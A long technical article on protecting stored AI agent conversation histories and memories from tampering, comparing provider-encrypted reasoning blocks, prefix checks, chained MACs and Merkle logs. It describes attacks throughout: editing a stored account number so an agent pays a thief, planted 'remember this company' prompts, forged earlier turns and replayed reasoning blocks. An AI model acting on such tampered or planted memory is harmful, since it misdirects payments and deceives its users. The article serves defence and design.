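Framework developers have a practical reason to leave this decision to others. If LangGraph checked tags by default, every application would need a key from its first run, and if a developer lost the key, every stored conversation would fail the check.

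The AWS guidance in effect puts the application's operator in control of the key. It proposes MACs from AWS KMS, a key management service that computes tags without releasing the key. An intruder who copies the application's files doesn't get the key, but one who controls the running server can still request tags until someone cuts off access. KMS can also let one program create tags and another only check them, which partly removes the usual weakness of MACs, that anyone who can check a tag can also create one.

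This is enough for a company that only wants to know whether someone has tampered with its records. If the user denies ever allowing payments of up to 500, settling the dispute would require the user's own digital signature on record 3.

### The model cannot do the checking

A tag is useful only if something recomputes it, and a language model is poorly suited to doing so. SHA-256, the hash function behind a common type of MAC, performs 64 rounds of arithmetic on each of more than 30 blocks in a 2-kilobyte message, and one wrong bit makes the result wrong. If the application pasted the tag into the prompt, it would be just another string of characters in the model's input. An attacker who could edit the message could also add the words "signature verified". The model could call a tool to do the arithmetic, but whether it did so would depend partly on the text that needs checking.

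The check therefore belongs in ordinary code, after the application fetches the records and before it builds the model's input. In LangGraph, the natural place is the checkpointer's loading routine, before it chooses a decoder. Every application that replays a conversation already has code at this point, so it can check a tag even though the model can't. The model's inability to do so may help explain why developers overlook the check, since the assistant answers just as fluently without one.

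Developers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. If the application drops the record and continues, the accounts assistant may lose a limit that the user set. If the application stops the run, anyone who can damage a record can stop the company's payments. Stopping is usually safer for an agent that handles money, because a late payment is easier to fix than one sent to a thief.

### What a check costs

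Computing time is not a good reason to skip the check. At 500 megabytes a second, a realistic speed for SHA-256 on one processor core, a message authentication code (MAC) over a 2-kilobyte message takes about 4 microseconds. A model call usually takes seconds. *Cloud Embeddings Lock You In, Sovereign Keeps You Free*, an article about memory software, quotes a 2025 benchmark in which requests containing the full conversation history took a median of 9.87 seconds, about 2.5 million times as long. The MAC time is an estimate, and the benchmark figure is second-hand and comes from older models, but even a model that answered in half a second would take more than 100,000 times as long as the MAC.

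A key management service adds more delay because each tag requires a request over the network. The request usually takes milliseconds, so the delay would be noticeable only if an application checked many records one after another.

Replacing keys, investigating false alarms and keeping extra records probably add more overhead than the MAC itself. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined a broader set of controls, including origin metadata, snapshots, audit logs and a policy check on every write. They found no published study that had systematically measured how much storage, delay and computing these controls add to agent memory. A developer can therefore show that a MAC adds little overhead, but has little evidence about the overhead of the system around it.

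### No common format to sign

A MAC covers exact bytes, and programs can write the same message in different ways. These two records mean the same thing to software that reads JSON:

`{"role": "user", "content": "Halden's account number is 4471."}`

`{"content": "Halden's account number is 4471.", "role": "user"}`

If a database changed the order of a record's fields, or a new version of a library changed the encoding, the record's hash would change and a genuine record would fail the check. Stores also differ in which fields a record contains.

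Within a single application, this is mostly a minor, solvable problem. LangGraph already saves each checkpoint as a string of bytes, so the application could compute a tag over those bytes together with the thread id. Nobody else would need to understand the format.

A common format matters more when two companies' agents share a memory, or when an outside auditor wants to check one. Lin and colleagues suggest building on PROV, a 2013 standard from the web standards body W3C that describes the origin of data using entities, activities and agents. For record 2, the entity would be the confirmation, the activity the model call, and the agent the accounts assistant. PROV supplies the vocabulary, but applications would still have to agree on how to turn such a description into bytes and sign it.

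Kaharova and Komenda propose signed metadata for each memory, giving its origin, author, timestamp and version. The signature would also have to cover the memory's text, or someone could put new text under genuine metadata. It would need to cover the thread id too, or someone could move the memory to another conversation.

### Few known victims

A company might reasonably spend its security budget on attacks that criminals already use. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who said in November 2026 that mainly researchers had demonstrated memory poisoning so far. He thought this gave companies time to prepare. According to the LangGraph advisories, the maintainers also knew of no real attacks through the checkpoint flaws.

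Attempts to plant memories do occur outside laboratories. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) describes companies that hide instructions in buttons on their websites. Clicking one sends the person's AI assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

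These findings weaken Kasabji's claim, but they add little to the case for MACs. The prompts are meant to make the assistant save a memory in the usual way, so an application that tagged its memories would tag these too. It is also unclear from the number of prompts how many worked.

Nobody seems to have documented a criminal editing stored messages to redirect an agent. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a store without checks would not detect the edit. The case for adding checks depends more on what the agent can do than on known attacks. Checks are probably not urgent for a chatbot that recommends films, but there is good reason to add them now for an assistant that pays invoices using account numbers from its own history.

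### What AWS and OWASP ask for

AWS lists skipping integrity checks on memory reads as an anti-pattern, and rates the risk of neglecting memory isolation and integrity as high. It recommends that the application get a MAC from KMS when it writes a memory and store the MAC beside the entry. When the application reads the entry back, it should recompute the MAC and compare the two. If they differ, it should assume that someone altered the record.

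AWS is less clear about who needs this. Its *Secure agent memory and state* sets the goal of tamper detection on every memory read, but the more detailed guidance recommends MACs for sensitive records. On AWS's five-level maturity scale, MAC checks on every read appear only at level 4. A company at level 3 could have separate memory for each user, encrypted storage and several layers of checks on new entries, and its assistant could still pay 9920. Encrypted storage would not prevent this, because the database decrypts and re-encrypts records for anyone who reaches them through an ordinary query.

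The guidance also overstates how well integrity checks on reads catch poisoning attempts. These checks detect changes made to stored data outside the application, but not hostile content that an agent saves in the usual way.

OWASP starts from that second problem. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main security risks for AI agents, includes memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead says the core issue is an agent that "does not just process untrusted input, but carries it forward". The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, similarly describes attackers who plant false knowledge that affects later sessions or other agents.

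Another vendor's summary, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, recommends checking new content, separating memory by user and customer, scoring entries by origin, letting unverified entries expire, and having people review high-risk recalls. Of these measures, only human review would be likely to catch the change to 9920, and only if the reviewer compared the number with a source outside the store.

OWASP also has a software project, Agent Memory Guard, that comes closer to the AWS approach. According to Lin and colleagues, it compares memories with stored hashes and can take snapshots and restore them. They treat the project as a sign of what the security community expects from production systems, not as a tested defence.

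### Nine functions of a governable memory

In the April 2026 version of their survey, Lin and colleagues compared six published memory architectures: MemGPT, MemoryBank, Mem0, MemOS, Collaborative Memory and CoALA. They looked for nine functions that would let an operator control what enters a memory, trace it and undo it. None of the six covered all nine. This table applies some of the nine functions to the Halden thread in LangGraph's SQLite store. LangGraph was not part of the comparison.

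| Function | What the survey asks | Halden thread in SQLite |
|---|---|---|
| Memory unit | Does each entry have its own identity? | Each checkpoint has an id |
| Write gate | Can the system check content before saving it? | The checkpointer saves the state it receives |
| Provenance metadata | Does the entry record its source, principal and context? | The row has a `source` field but no writer's name |
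| Versioning | Does the system keep snapshots, logs of writes or differences between versions? | Each step adds a checkpoint |
| Trust or sensitivity labels | Can later steps see how far to trust an entry? | The table has no column for this |
| Principal scoping | Does retrieval respect the boundaries between users? | The query selects by thread id, not by user |

The comparison relies on published descriptions, so some systems may have functions that their developers never described. It still suggests that these stores lack checks because their designers were working on something else. Lin and colleagues observe that Mem0 and MemoryBank concentrate on capability and efficiency and do not keep a version history. The benchmarks that the survey covered in April gave designers little reason to change this. The long-term memory benchmarks mostly measured how well agents recall and use information,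 and the security benchmarks barely covered the storage stage.

MemOS rates best on rollback because it attaches source, version and sensitivity data to each memory, but the researchers knew of no published test of whether it could return to a safe state after an attack. MemOS and the survey share several authors, as a later version of the survey discloses.

That later version, updated to November 2026, organises the requirements into five: authorised writes, visible provenance, retrieval limited to the right principals, rollback, and deletion that someone can verify. The first comes closest to an integrity check. For a store with contents *M*ₜ at time *t*, it requires that

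for every entry *m* in *M*ₜ: src(*m*) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(*m*), *m*, *w*(*m*)) = 1

Here src(*m*) is the principal who wrote the entry, ⊥ means no writer is known, and *w*(*m*) is the time of writing. The function auth equals 1 only if the system has authenticated the writer, linked the writer to that write, and found that the rules in force at the time allowed it. An entry changed to 9920 should fail, because the user never made that write. But the condition applies only to entries still in the store. If someone deletes record 3, or restores an old copy in which every entry was once authorised, the entries in the store still satisfy the condition.

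## What do model providers already sign, and what does that protect?

Model providers already use secret keys to check one part of a replayed conversation, the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each send this reasoning to the application in encrypted form and check it when the application sends it back. The messages around it, such as the ones with Halden's account number, get much less protection.

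Providers encrypt the model's reasoning and send it to the application, which stores it and returns it with the next request. A model that keeps nothing between requests needs its earlier reasoning back to build on it, for instance after pausing to call a payment tool. Providers don't want customers to read the reasoning because a competitor could train its own model on it, a practice called distillation.

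### A protected block next to an unprotected answer

Anthropic's API returns the reasoning in a thinking block placed before the answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the block's `thinking` field holds a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, nothing at all. The `signature` field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. If the accounts assistant ran on Claude, record 2 might look like this:

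`{"role": "assistant", "content": [{"type": "thinking", "thinking": "", "signature": (encrypted reasoning)}, {"type": "text", "text": "Noted. Halden's account number is 4471."}]}`

When the application sends this record back, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature, verifies that Claude generated the reasoning, and adds it to the model's input. The request fails if the signature is truncated, altered or empty, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*.

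Neither the company running the accounts assistant nor its auditor can verify a thinking block without sending it to Anthropic, so the `signature` field does not work like a digital signature.

This basic check does not cover the answer. Suppose someone changes 4471 to 9920 in record 1 and in the text of record 2, but leaves the thinking block alone. The block still passes. The hidden reasoning may mention 4471, so the model could receive both numbers. An intruder can avoid that by deleting the block, because Anthropic lets applications leave out reasoning from earlier turns unless a tool call is still in progress. The missing block would not look suspicious either, because Claude skips thinking on requests it judges simple, and noting an account number is a simple request.

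The user's messages and the output of the application's own tools have no signature. With only the basic check, someone could rewrite, delete or reorder them without causing an error.

### OpenAI's reasoning items and Google's thought signatures

OpenAI's counterpart to the thinking block is the reasoning item. A developer can receive one in portable form by telling OpenAI not to store the response and requesting the `encrypted_content` field. The code in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, then adds the model's entire output to the conversation and sends it with the next question.

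A reasoning item also has an id and a list of readable summaries, which may be empty. One contributor to the same thread expected OpenAI to accept invented ids and summaries, because a server that stores nothing has no record to compare them with. This prediction was untested and did not cover the encrypted part.

Google attaches its encrypted reasoning to individual parts of a response as signatures. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 applications must return these signatures with function calls, which are the model's requests to run a tool. If the accounts assistant ran on Gemini 3 and was in the middle of paying Halden, the API would reject a request whose payment call lacked its signature. The API does not check signatures from earlier turns or require them on ordinary text. All four Halden records are ordinary text from earlier turns, so the API would accept the change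 to 9920.

Google also documents two placeholder values that skip the check. They are meant for function calls that the application made itself or that came from another company's model. This makes sense for a feature designed to keep a model's reasoning continuous, but someone who can edit the store can use the placeholders too.

### Green's replay experiments

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green was setting up an agent when Claude's API returned an error about a signature. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) describes the weekend he then spent experimenting with Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs.

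Green first tried tampering with the encrypted data, and any change produced an error. Anthropic's blocks contain several unreadable fields, and he could not replace one with a field from another block. He found no real digital signature in them and concluded that both companies use authenticated encryption.

He then replayed unmodified blocks. Both companies accepted older blocks in the same session, in other sessions, and in sessions belonging to a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks from other models, while the Claude models were more restrictive.

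Green inferred that each company probably protects all its customers' reasoning with a single global key. His results fit this but don't prove it. A company with a separate key for each account could also accept a block from another account, if the block indicated which key to use and the server didn't check that the key belonged to the sender's account. Either way, the server checked that the company had produced the block, but not that it belonged in the conversation.

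A global key would also matter to customers who have arranged for the provider not to retain their data, because their own stores would hold reasoning encrypted under the same key as everyone else's. Green suspected that the companies seldom change this key.

The server accepting a block does not show that the model used its contents, and most replayed blocks had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and Green replayed the block in a new session under another account. The model then produced the same number without being asked for it. This is good evidence that replayed reasoning can reach the model and influence its answer, but not that an attacker can control the result. When Green had told the model to keep information out of its answers, it mostly still did so after a replay.

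He advised providers to improve their key management so that blocks would not work across sessions or accounts. He also warned developers not to let users insert their own JSON into a conversation. The website plugins that accept the whole history from a visitor's browser allow something like this, so a visitor might be able to add a genuine block from elsewhere.

OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his report, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in the replays but might add a warning to its documentation. Green called this a fine decision but doubted that application developers could be trusted to handle the problem.

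An earlier incident is hard to reconcile with Green's results. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) work on LiteLLM, a tool that distributes requests among model accounts. In February 2026, they reported that OpenAI was rejecting reasoning items created under a different organisation, with an error message about mismatched organisation ids. OpenAI therefore had some form of account check three months before Green's replays succeeded, though it may have covered only some models or types of account.

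In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all be moved between conversations, which had consequences for privacy and security. They also reported that the companies had since tightened their checks.

### Tying a block to its place

Authenticated encryption can protect a message together with some context that is not part of the encrypted text. A provider could use this to tie reasoning to the place where the model produced it:

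*c* = Enc(*k*, *r*, *a*), where *a* = (account, model, H(*p*))

Here *r* is the reasoning, *k* the provider's key and *c* the resulting block. H is a hash function, and *p* is everything that came before the block. When the block comes back, the server recomputes *a* from the new request. If any part of *a* differs from the original, decryption fails. Providers' actual formats may differ, and a provider may let several related models read the same block, but the formula shows what each part of the context adds.

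Including the account stops an attacker from using a block made under the attacker's own account. It does not stop someone from moving a block between two threads under the same company account, such as the Halden thread and one about another supplier.

Including *p* prevents most such moves, because the two threads contain different messages. It also ties the block to its position, so a block that originally followed three messages will not decrypt after five. Since *p* contains the text of the earlier messages, the block now protects those too, much like the chained tags in a tamper-evident log.

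Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* describes a "prefix check": the API accepts a returned thinking block only if the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message are unchanged. In an announcement with the same title, Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, because a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning. The check therefore protects stored conversations only as a side effect.

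The prefix check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but older accounts can choose it for individual requests. The newest models, along with Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also restrict each block to the account that produced it and linked accounts. The API omits blocks from any other account without returning an error.

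OpenAI's current practice is less clear. Panfilov and colleagues cite binding to the conversation and the model as an example of the new checks, but they don't specify which company uses which checks.

### The Halden thread under the prefix check

Assume that Claude thought before both of its replies, so that records 2 and 4 each begin with a thinking block. Anthropic's rules lead to these results when the application next sends the thread:

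| Change to the stored thread | Basic check | Prefix check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the encrypted reasoning in record 4 | Error | Error |
| 4471 becomes 9920 in records 1 and 2 | Accepted | Error |
| Record 2 disappears | Accepted | Error |
| In the text of record 4, the limit of 500 becomes 5,000 | Accepted | Accepted |
| A forged user message appears after record 4 | Accepted | Accepted |
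| Records 3 and 4 disappear | Accepted | Accepted |
| 4471 becomes 9920, and both thinking blocks disappear | Accepted | Accepted |

The prefix check is an improvement because it catches the simple edit to 9920. But each block covers only what came before it. No block yet covers the text of record 4, which comes after the last thinking block, or a message added at the end. If someone deletes the end of a thread or restores an old copy, every remaining block still matches.

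The last row shows the most serious gap. Someone who can edit the database can also remove the thinking blocks, and Anthropic has no record of how many there should be. An application could keep its own count outside the database, but it might as well keep a MAC of the whole thread there.

Later replies can also make a successful edit harder to find. Suppose someone raises the limit in record 4 to 5,000 before the Halden invoice arrives. Claude reads the altered thread, thinks about the invoice, and returns a new block tied to everything it read, including the 5,000. If the developer later restored the genuine limit of 500, the new block would fail the prefix check. The check can detect that a history has changed since the model last read it, but it can't confirm that the history was true when the model read it.

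### When genuine blocks stop working

Some applications change earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons. If the accounts assistant's system prompt includes the current date, the prompt will have changed when the invoice arrives a week later, and the thread will fail the prefix check even though nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic lists other causes, including reminders that an application inserts and later removes, changes to the available tools, and summaries that replace old messages while keeping recent ones.

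Anthropic's main advice is to treat the history as append-only. New instructions should go into new messages, and Anthropic's server can do any summarising, since its summaries never trigger the error. A developer can also tell the API to drop the affected blocks and continue. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because the model then works without its earlier reasoning and may generate many more tokens.

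When the API drops blocks in this way, its response lists them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, suggests logging these lists to find places where an application edits its own history. The same log could reveal tampering, but only after the model has answered using the altered messages.

If the accounts application switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API drops Fable's thinking blocks without an error, because Opus cannot read them. The blocks become usable again if the application switches back, so Anthropic tells developers to keep them in the store. But if a developer removes a password or personal data from a conversation, Anthropic advises also deleting every thinking block after the point where that information first appeared, since the encrypted reasoning may repeat it.

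Provider faults can also cause stored blocks to be rejected. On 23 January 2026, Claude's API began returning "invalid signature" errors when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's own platform and those of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports a fix for new requests the same day. It also warns that responses from an eight-hour period might continue to fail if an application later sent them to a different platform. An application that had saved such a response could therefore hit the error long after the incident.

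OpenAI's account check caused similar trouble for a user of its coding agent, Codex. After reaching a usage limit, the user switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key and could no longer resume a saved session, according to the forum thread *Codex App*. Another user replied that the only way to continue was to remove the reasoning items from the local conversation files. Copying the old text into a new session was possible, but lost detail in long conversations.

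Sometimes the application's store discards the signature. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that Google's agent toolkit seemed to strip thought signatures before saving conversations to a PostgreSQL database. When the agent reloaded a conversation, Gemini rejected it because a signature was missing. This is one developer's diagnosis, but it shows how a store that saves only predefined fields can break the provider's signature check.

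The usual remedy for all these failures is to strip the encrypted blocks and try again, which Anthropic offers as an option when a prefix check fails. This lets the conversation continue, but an application that does it automatically will also do it after an attack. If someone changed 4471 to 9920, the first request would fail, the application would remove the blocks, and the second request would send the money to 9920. An application that handles payments should at least compare the thread with another copy before it retries.

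### Letting the provider keep the history

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reported in March 2025 that many models accepted invented earlier turns, and recommended that providers sign conversation histories or keep them on their own servers. Anthropic's prefix check provides part of what a signed history would. OpenAI's conversation objects are an example of server-side storage, where OpenAI stores the messages and the application keeps only an id.

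If the Halden thread were stored at OpenAI, changing 4471 in the application's SQLite file would have no effect, because the model would receive OpenAI's copy. Editing tool output, reordering messages or deleting records in that file would also have no effect. Storing the thread at OpenAI therefore protects much more of the conversation than a signature on the reasoning alone.

Some risks remain. The application still has to store the conversation id, and someone who replaced it with the id of another conversation could make the assistant continue the wrong thread. If the application refers to previous responses instead, substituting an older response id would roll the thread back to an earlier point. Someone who stole the company's API key could also add messages directly.

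The clearest drawback is that the provider has to retain the conversation. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI does not store these customers' responses even if the developer asks it to, so they have to keep and protect the history themselves. A company handling medical or financial records may well want zero retention and a history that nobody in its own systems can alter, but OpenAI's stored responses cannot provide both.

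Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, and its *Release notes* allow exceptions only with the company's express authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this policy with a system OpenAI is testing, which looks for misuse across related requests while keeping zero retention. Retention alone does not protect the Halden thread, because if the application sends its own copy of the history, the model reads that copy regardless of what is in the provider's logs.

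A conversation stored by the provider is also harder to move. OpenAI does not supply encrypted reasoning for responses that it stores, as a developer complained in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*. The developer had relied on the encrypted copies to move conversations between projects and to resume them after more than 30 days. Developers can send the visible messages to another company's model, but that model can't use the hidden reasoning.

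Finally, the company has to rely on the provider's record. In a dispute over record 3, OpenAI's copy is useful evidence because nobody could change it by editing the application's database. But it is weaker evidence than the user's own signature, because the operator can add or remove items through its API account and OpenAI controls the servers.

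## How can a conversation log be made tamper-evident?

The company running the accounts assistant can protect its own copy of the Halden thread without a model provider's help. It needs a secret key and a few dozen bytes of storage per thread outside the conversation database. The main difficulty is deciding what each tag should cover. Some published designs protect every record individually but would not detect the deletion of the last one.

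### A tag on each record

The simplest protection is a MAC on each record. When the application saves record *i*, it computes

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, *r*ᵢ)

and stores the tag beside the record. Here *r*ᵢ includes the role as well as the text, since otherwise someone could relabel a user message as a system message. When the application loads the thread, it recomputes the tags and stops if one doesn't match.

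The tags catch edited and invented records, so the edit from 4471 to 9920 now fails verification, as does an invented message that raises the limit to 5,000. But a tag stays valid when its record is moved or other records are deleted. If someone deletes record 3, the other three still pass. If the same key protects two threads, a message the user wrote about a different supplier, "Pay them up to 20,000 without asking", also passes when someone copies it into this thread.

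AWS's implementation steps go no further and do not mention an entry's position. This approach suits separate notes in long-term memory better than a conversation, because the notes have no order to protect.

The tags also have to cover everything the application replays. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a check, in ordinary code outside the model, that drops any memory without a valid tag. An attacker could get around it by delivering the same text as tool output, because only the memories were tagged.

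### Adding the thread and the position

The next version of the tag also covers where the record belongs:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, thread id, *i*, *r*ᵢ)

The permission about the other supplier now fails because its tag contains a different thread id. If record 3 disappears, the application finds positions 1, 2 and 4 and reports a gap. Renumbering record 4 to hide the gap makes its tag fail. This step catches moved records, reordered records and deletions from the middle of the thread. Someone can still delete record 4, or records 3 and 4 together, from the end of the thread without being detected, because the remaining positions have no gap.

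*SMSR* (2026), a proposed defence for agent memories, tags each entry's content with a session id and a timestamp, but not its position. It would detect an entry moved from another session but not a deletion, because timestamps don't show how many entries there should be.

Someone could also replace a single record with an older version of it. Suppose the user first set the limit in record 3 at 2,000, then corrected it to 500, and the application overwrote the record. Anyone who kept a copy of the earlier version has a genuine tag for position 3 of the Halden thread and can restore the 2,000 limit.

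### Chaining the tags

To prevent that, each tag can cover the one before it:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, thread id, *i*, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

with a fixed value for *t*₀. The application computed *t*₄ after the user had corrected the limit, so *t*₄ depends on the 500. If someone puts back the version with 2,000, record 4 fails. They would have to restore every later record from the same old copy too, which amounts to rolling back the end of the thread.

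The idea is much older than language models. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, traces it to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which timestamped documents by linking hashes. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) applied it to logs on machines that an attacker might take over.

A chain without a secret key is much weaker. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that links its records with plain SHA-256 hashes, beginning from the word "GENESIS", and states that this reveals modification and deletion. The chain reveals an edit only if the hashes aren't recomputed afterward. Someone who can rewrite the file could change 4471 to 9920 and recompute every later hash in a fraction of a second. They could also delete the last records without recomputing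 anything.

Even with a key, the chain only shows that the remaining records are consistent with each other, so it cannot detect a rollback of the whole thread to an older version.

### Keeping the latest tag elsewhere

The application therefore needs to store the number of records and the latest tag, together called the head, somewhere else. For the Halden thread, the head is (4, *t*₄). If someone deletes record 4, the chain ends at (3, *t*₃), which doesn't match the stored head. After Halden changes banks and the user and assistant exchange two more messages, the head is (6, *t*₆), so a restored four-record version doesn't match either. Storing the head makes all five integrity faults detectable.

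The second store needs its own credentials and backups. If the company restored both stores from the same backup, the old thread and old head would agree. The second store should also reject any head with a lower count than the one it holds. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives a similar example from security hardware, a one-time-password token that keeps its counter only for a session. To keep the counter safely across restarts, the token has to anchor it in storage that rejects replayed old values.

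The application should save each record before updating the head, because a crash could happen between the two steps. A crash would then leave one extra record whose tag follows correctly from the stored head. Only a holder of the key could have made that tag, so the application can accept the record and update the head. If the application updated the head first, a crash would look exactly like a deletion. The application should also wait until the head covers a message before acting on that message. Otherwise it might pay Halden based on a record that someone could then remove without trace.

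Updating the head after every message requires an extra write each time. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, signs the latest hash or records it externally at intervals. The interval determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. A dangerous robot might do this after every privileged action, while a simulator might do so only at the end of a mission. By the same reasoning, the accounts assistant should update the head at least before every payment.

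*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites measurements by Jin and colleagues in which hash checks on stored state lengthened whole runs by about 2 to 4 percent. A chain requires the application to read every record from the start, but an application that replays the full log already does that.

### Exact bytes, checked before decoding

The formula separates its parts with commas, but the application must also keep them separate in the bytes it tags. If it simply joined the parts, position 2 of a thread called "halden1" and position 12 of a thread called "halden" would both begin with "halden12", and a tag for one might be valid for the other. The usual solution is to write the length of each part before it, so that only one set of parts can produce a given string of bytes. SMSR's published formula joins its three parts without showing any separation, so a developer who copies it should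 add the lengths.

Many strings of bytes can represent the same JSON record. A canonical encoding picks one of them. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785, 2020) sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write numbers. An amount written as 320.00 becomes 320, whichever program saved it. The scheme doesn't make different Unicode spellings of the same accented letter equal, so two programs can still encode the same supplier's name differently.

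Avoiding re-encoding is often simpler. NovaFabric uses the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, a format from software supply-chain security that signs the stored bytes along with a label for their type. An application that keeps the original bytes can check them years later, even if a newer library would encode the record differently.

For LangGraph, the tag should cover the `type` column as well as the bytes in `checkpoint`, and the check has to run before decoding. GitLab's *Advisory Database* notes that code run by a hostile checkpoint could read the server's environment variables. If the MAC key were one of them, the attacker could make valid tags for everything else.

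### Merkle trees

If the company keeps all its customers' records in one chained log, an outside auditor who wants to check only record 3 of the Halden thread has to start from a point already known to be good and recompute every link up to the latest one. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter.

The tree starts with a hash of each record. For a log that holds only the four Halden records, the calculation is

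*h*ᵢ = H(0 ‖ *r*ᵢ)

*a* = H(1 ‖ *h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *b* = H(1 ‖ *h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

root = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*)

The leading byte is 0 for a record and 1 for a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The company signs the root and the number of records, and gives both to the auditor.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3, it consists of *h*₄ and *a*. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with *h*₄ to get *b*, combines *a* with *b*, and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. In a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash.

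A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains every record of an older one, in the same order. If the log grows from four records to six, the company supplies only *c* = H(1 ‖ *h*₅ ‖ *h*₆), and the auditor checks that H(1 ‖ old root ‖ *c*) equals the new root. If the company had changed 4471 in the meantime, it could not produce a *c* that passed this check.

Crosby and Wallach described both kinds of short proof for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). The specification RFC 6962 (2013) used these proofs for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets anyone look for wrongly issued website certificates. RFC 9162 formally replaced RFC 6962 in 2021 and keeps the same tree. MemLineage, which tracks the origin of agent memories, also uses a Merkle log.

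An inclusion proof doesn't show that a record still applies. If the user gave permission for payments in record 3 and cancelled it in record 7, the proof for record 3 would remain valid. To know the current rules, the application needs the complete thread and its latest head.

### Choosing and keeping keys

A MAC is usually enough for the application's own checks, and it is faster and shorter than a signature. The common SHA-256 version takes 32 bytes, while a signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes 64. Outsiders need a signature, but the accounts application could put a MAC on every record and sign only the head, which would give outsiders a signature to check with little overhead.

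A signature can also come from someone closer to the origin of a message. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes a gateway in front of the model that signs the parts of a response an agent will act on. A small program beside the agent checks the signatures, so an intermediary between the gateway and the agent can't change those parts unnoticed. If the accounts application kept these signatures with records 2 and 4, an auditor could tell the model's replies from ones the company wrote later. This would work only if someone other than the company ran the gateway.

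The key should not be in the conversation database or its backups. An environment variable is better, but any code running inside the application can read it. A key management service or a hardware key store prevents that code from reading the key.

Keys also need replacing from time to time. In SMSR, a new key makes every older memory invalid, which would leave the accounts assistant with no supplier details. An application can avoid this by storing a key id in each record, including that id in the tag, and keeping old keys only to check older memories.

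If an intruder may have copied the key on 3 November, the tags on records dated October no longer prove anything, because the intruder can make new tags with any date. The company can still use a head that an outside party received in October to identify which old records are genuine, and then tag those again with a new key.

Schneier and Kelsey's design limits this damage by changing the key after every record:

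*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

The application then erases *k*ᵢ. An intruder who obtains the current key can compute later keys but not earlier ones, and so cannot forge tags for records from before the break-in. This property, called forward integrity, suits an audit log well because a separate auditor holds the original key and rarely reads the log. The accounts application reads old records every time the user writes to it, but it has erased the keys it would need to check them, so it would have to rely on a separate service to do so.

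### When the application itself is compromised

None of this protects the thread from an attacker who controls the application. A compromised application that holds the key can sign anything, and moving the key to a hardware key store doesn't prevent this, because the store computes a tag for whatever the application sends it.

The attacker doesn't need to take over the program. *ElephantAgent* (2026), a system for protecting agent state, considers a web page that gets an agent to carry out a harmful operation, which the system then commits as an authorised change. The integrity check passes, though the system's ledger of past states can help someone find the change later and return to a good version.

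Outside parties and special hardware can make such forgeries harder to carry out or to hide.

An outside witness receives each new root of a Merkle log, checks a consistency proof against the previous root, and signs the new one. The company then can't rewrite an old record without the witness noticing. Witnesses also make it harder for the company to show the user a log with a limit of 500 and the auditor one with a limit of 5,000, as long as the user and auditor accept only roots signed by the same witnesses. The witness needs to see only hashes, so it can't tell whether the records are true.

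NovaFabric adds a trusted timestamp, which proves that a log existed before a certain time. A timestamp is weaker than a witness, because a company could obtain timestamps for two versions of a log and choose between them later. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead records commitments to its logs on a blockchain. It points out that AWS CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes, still requires trust in AWS as the operator, so it doesn't help if the operator is a party to the dispute.

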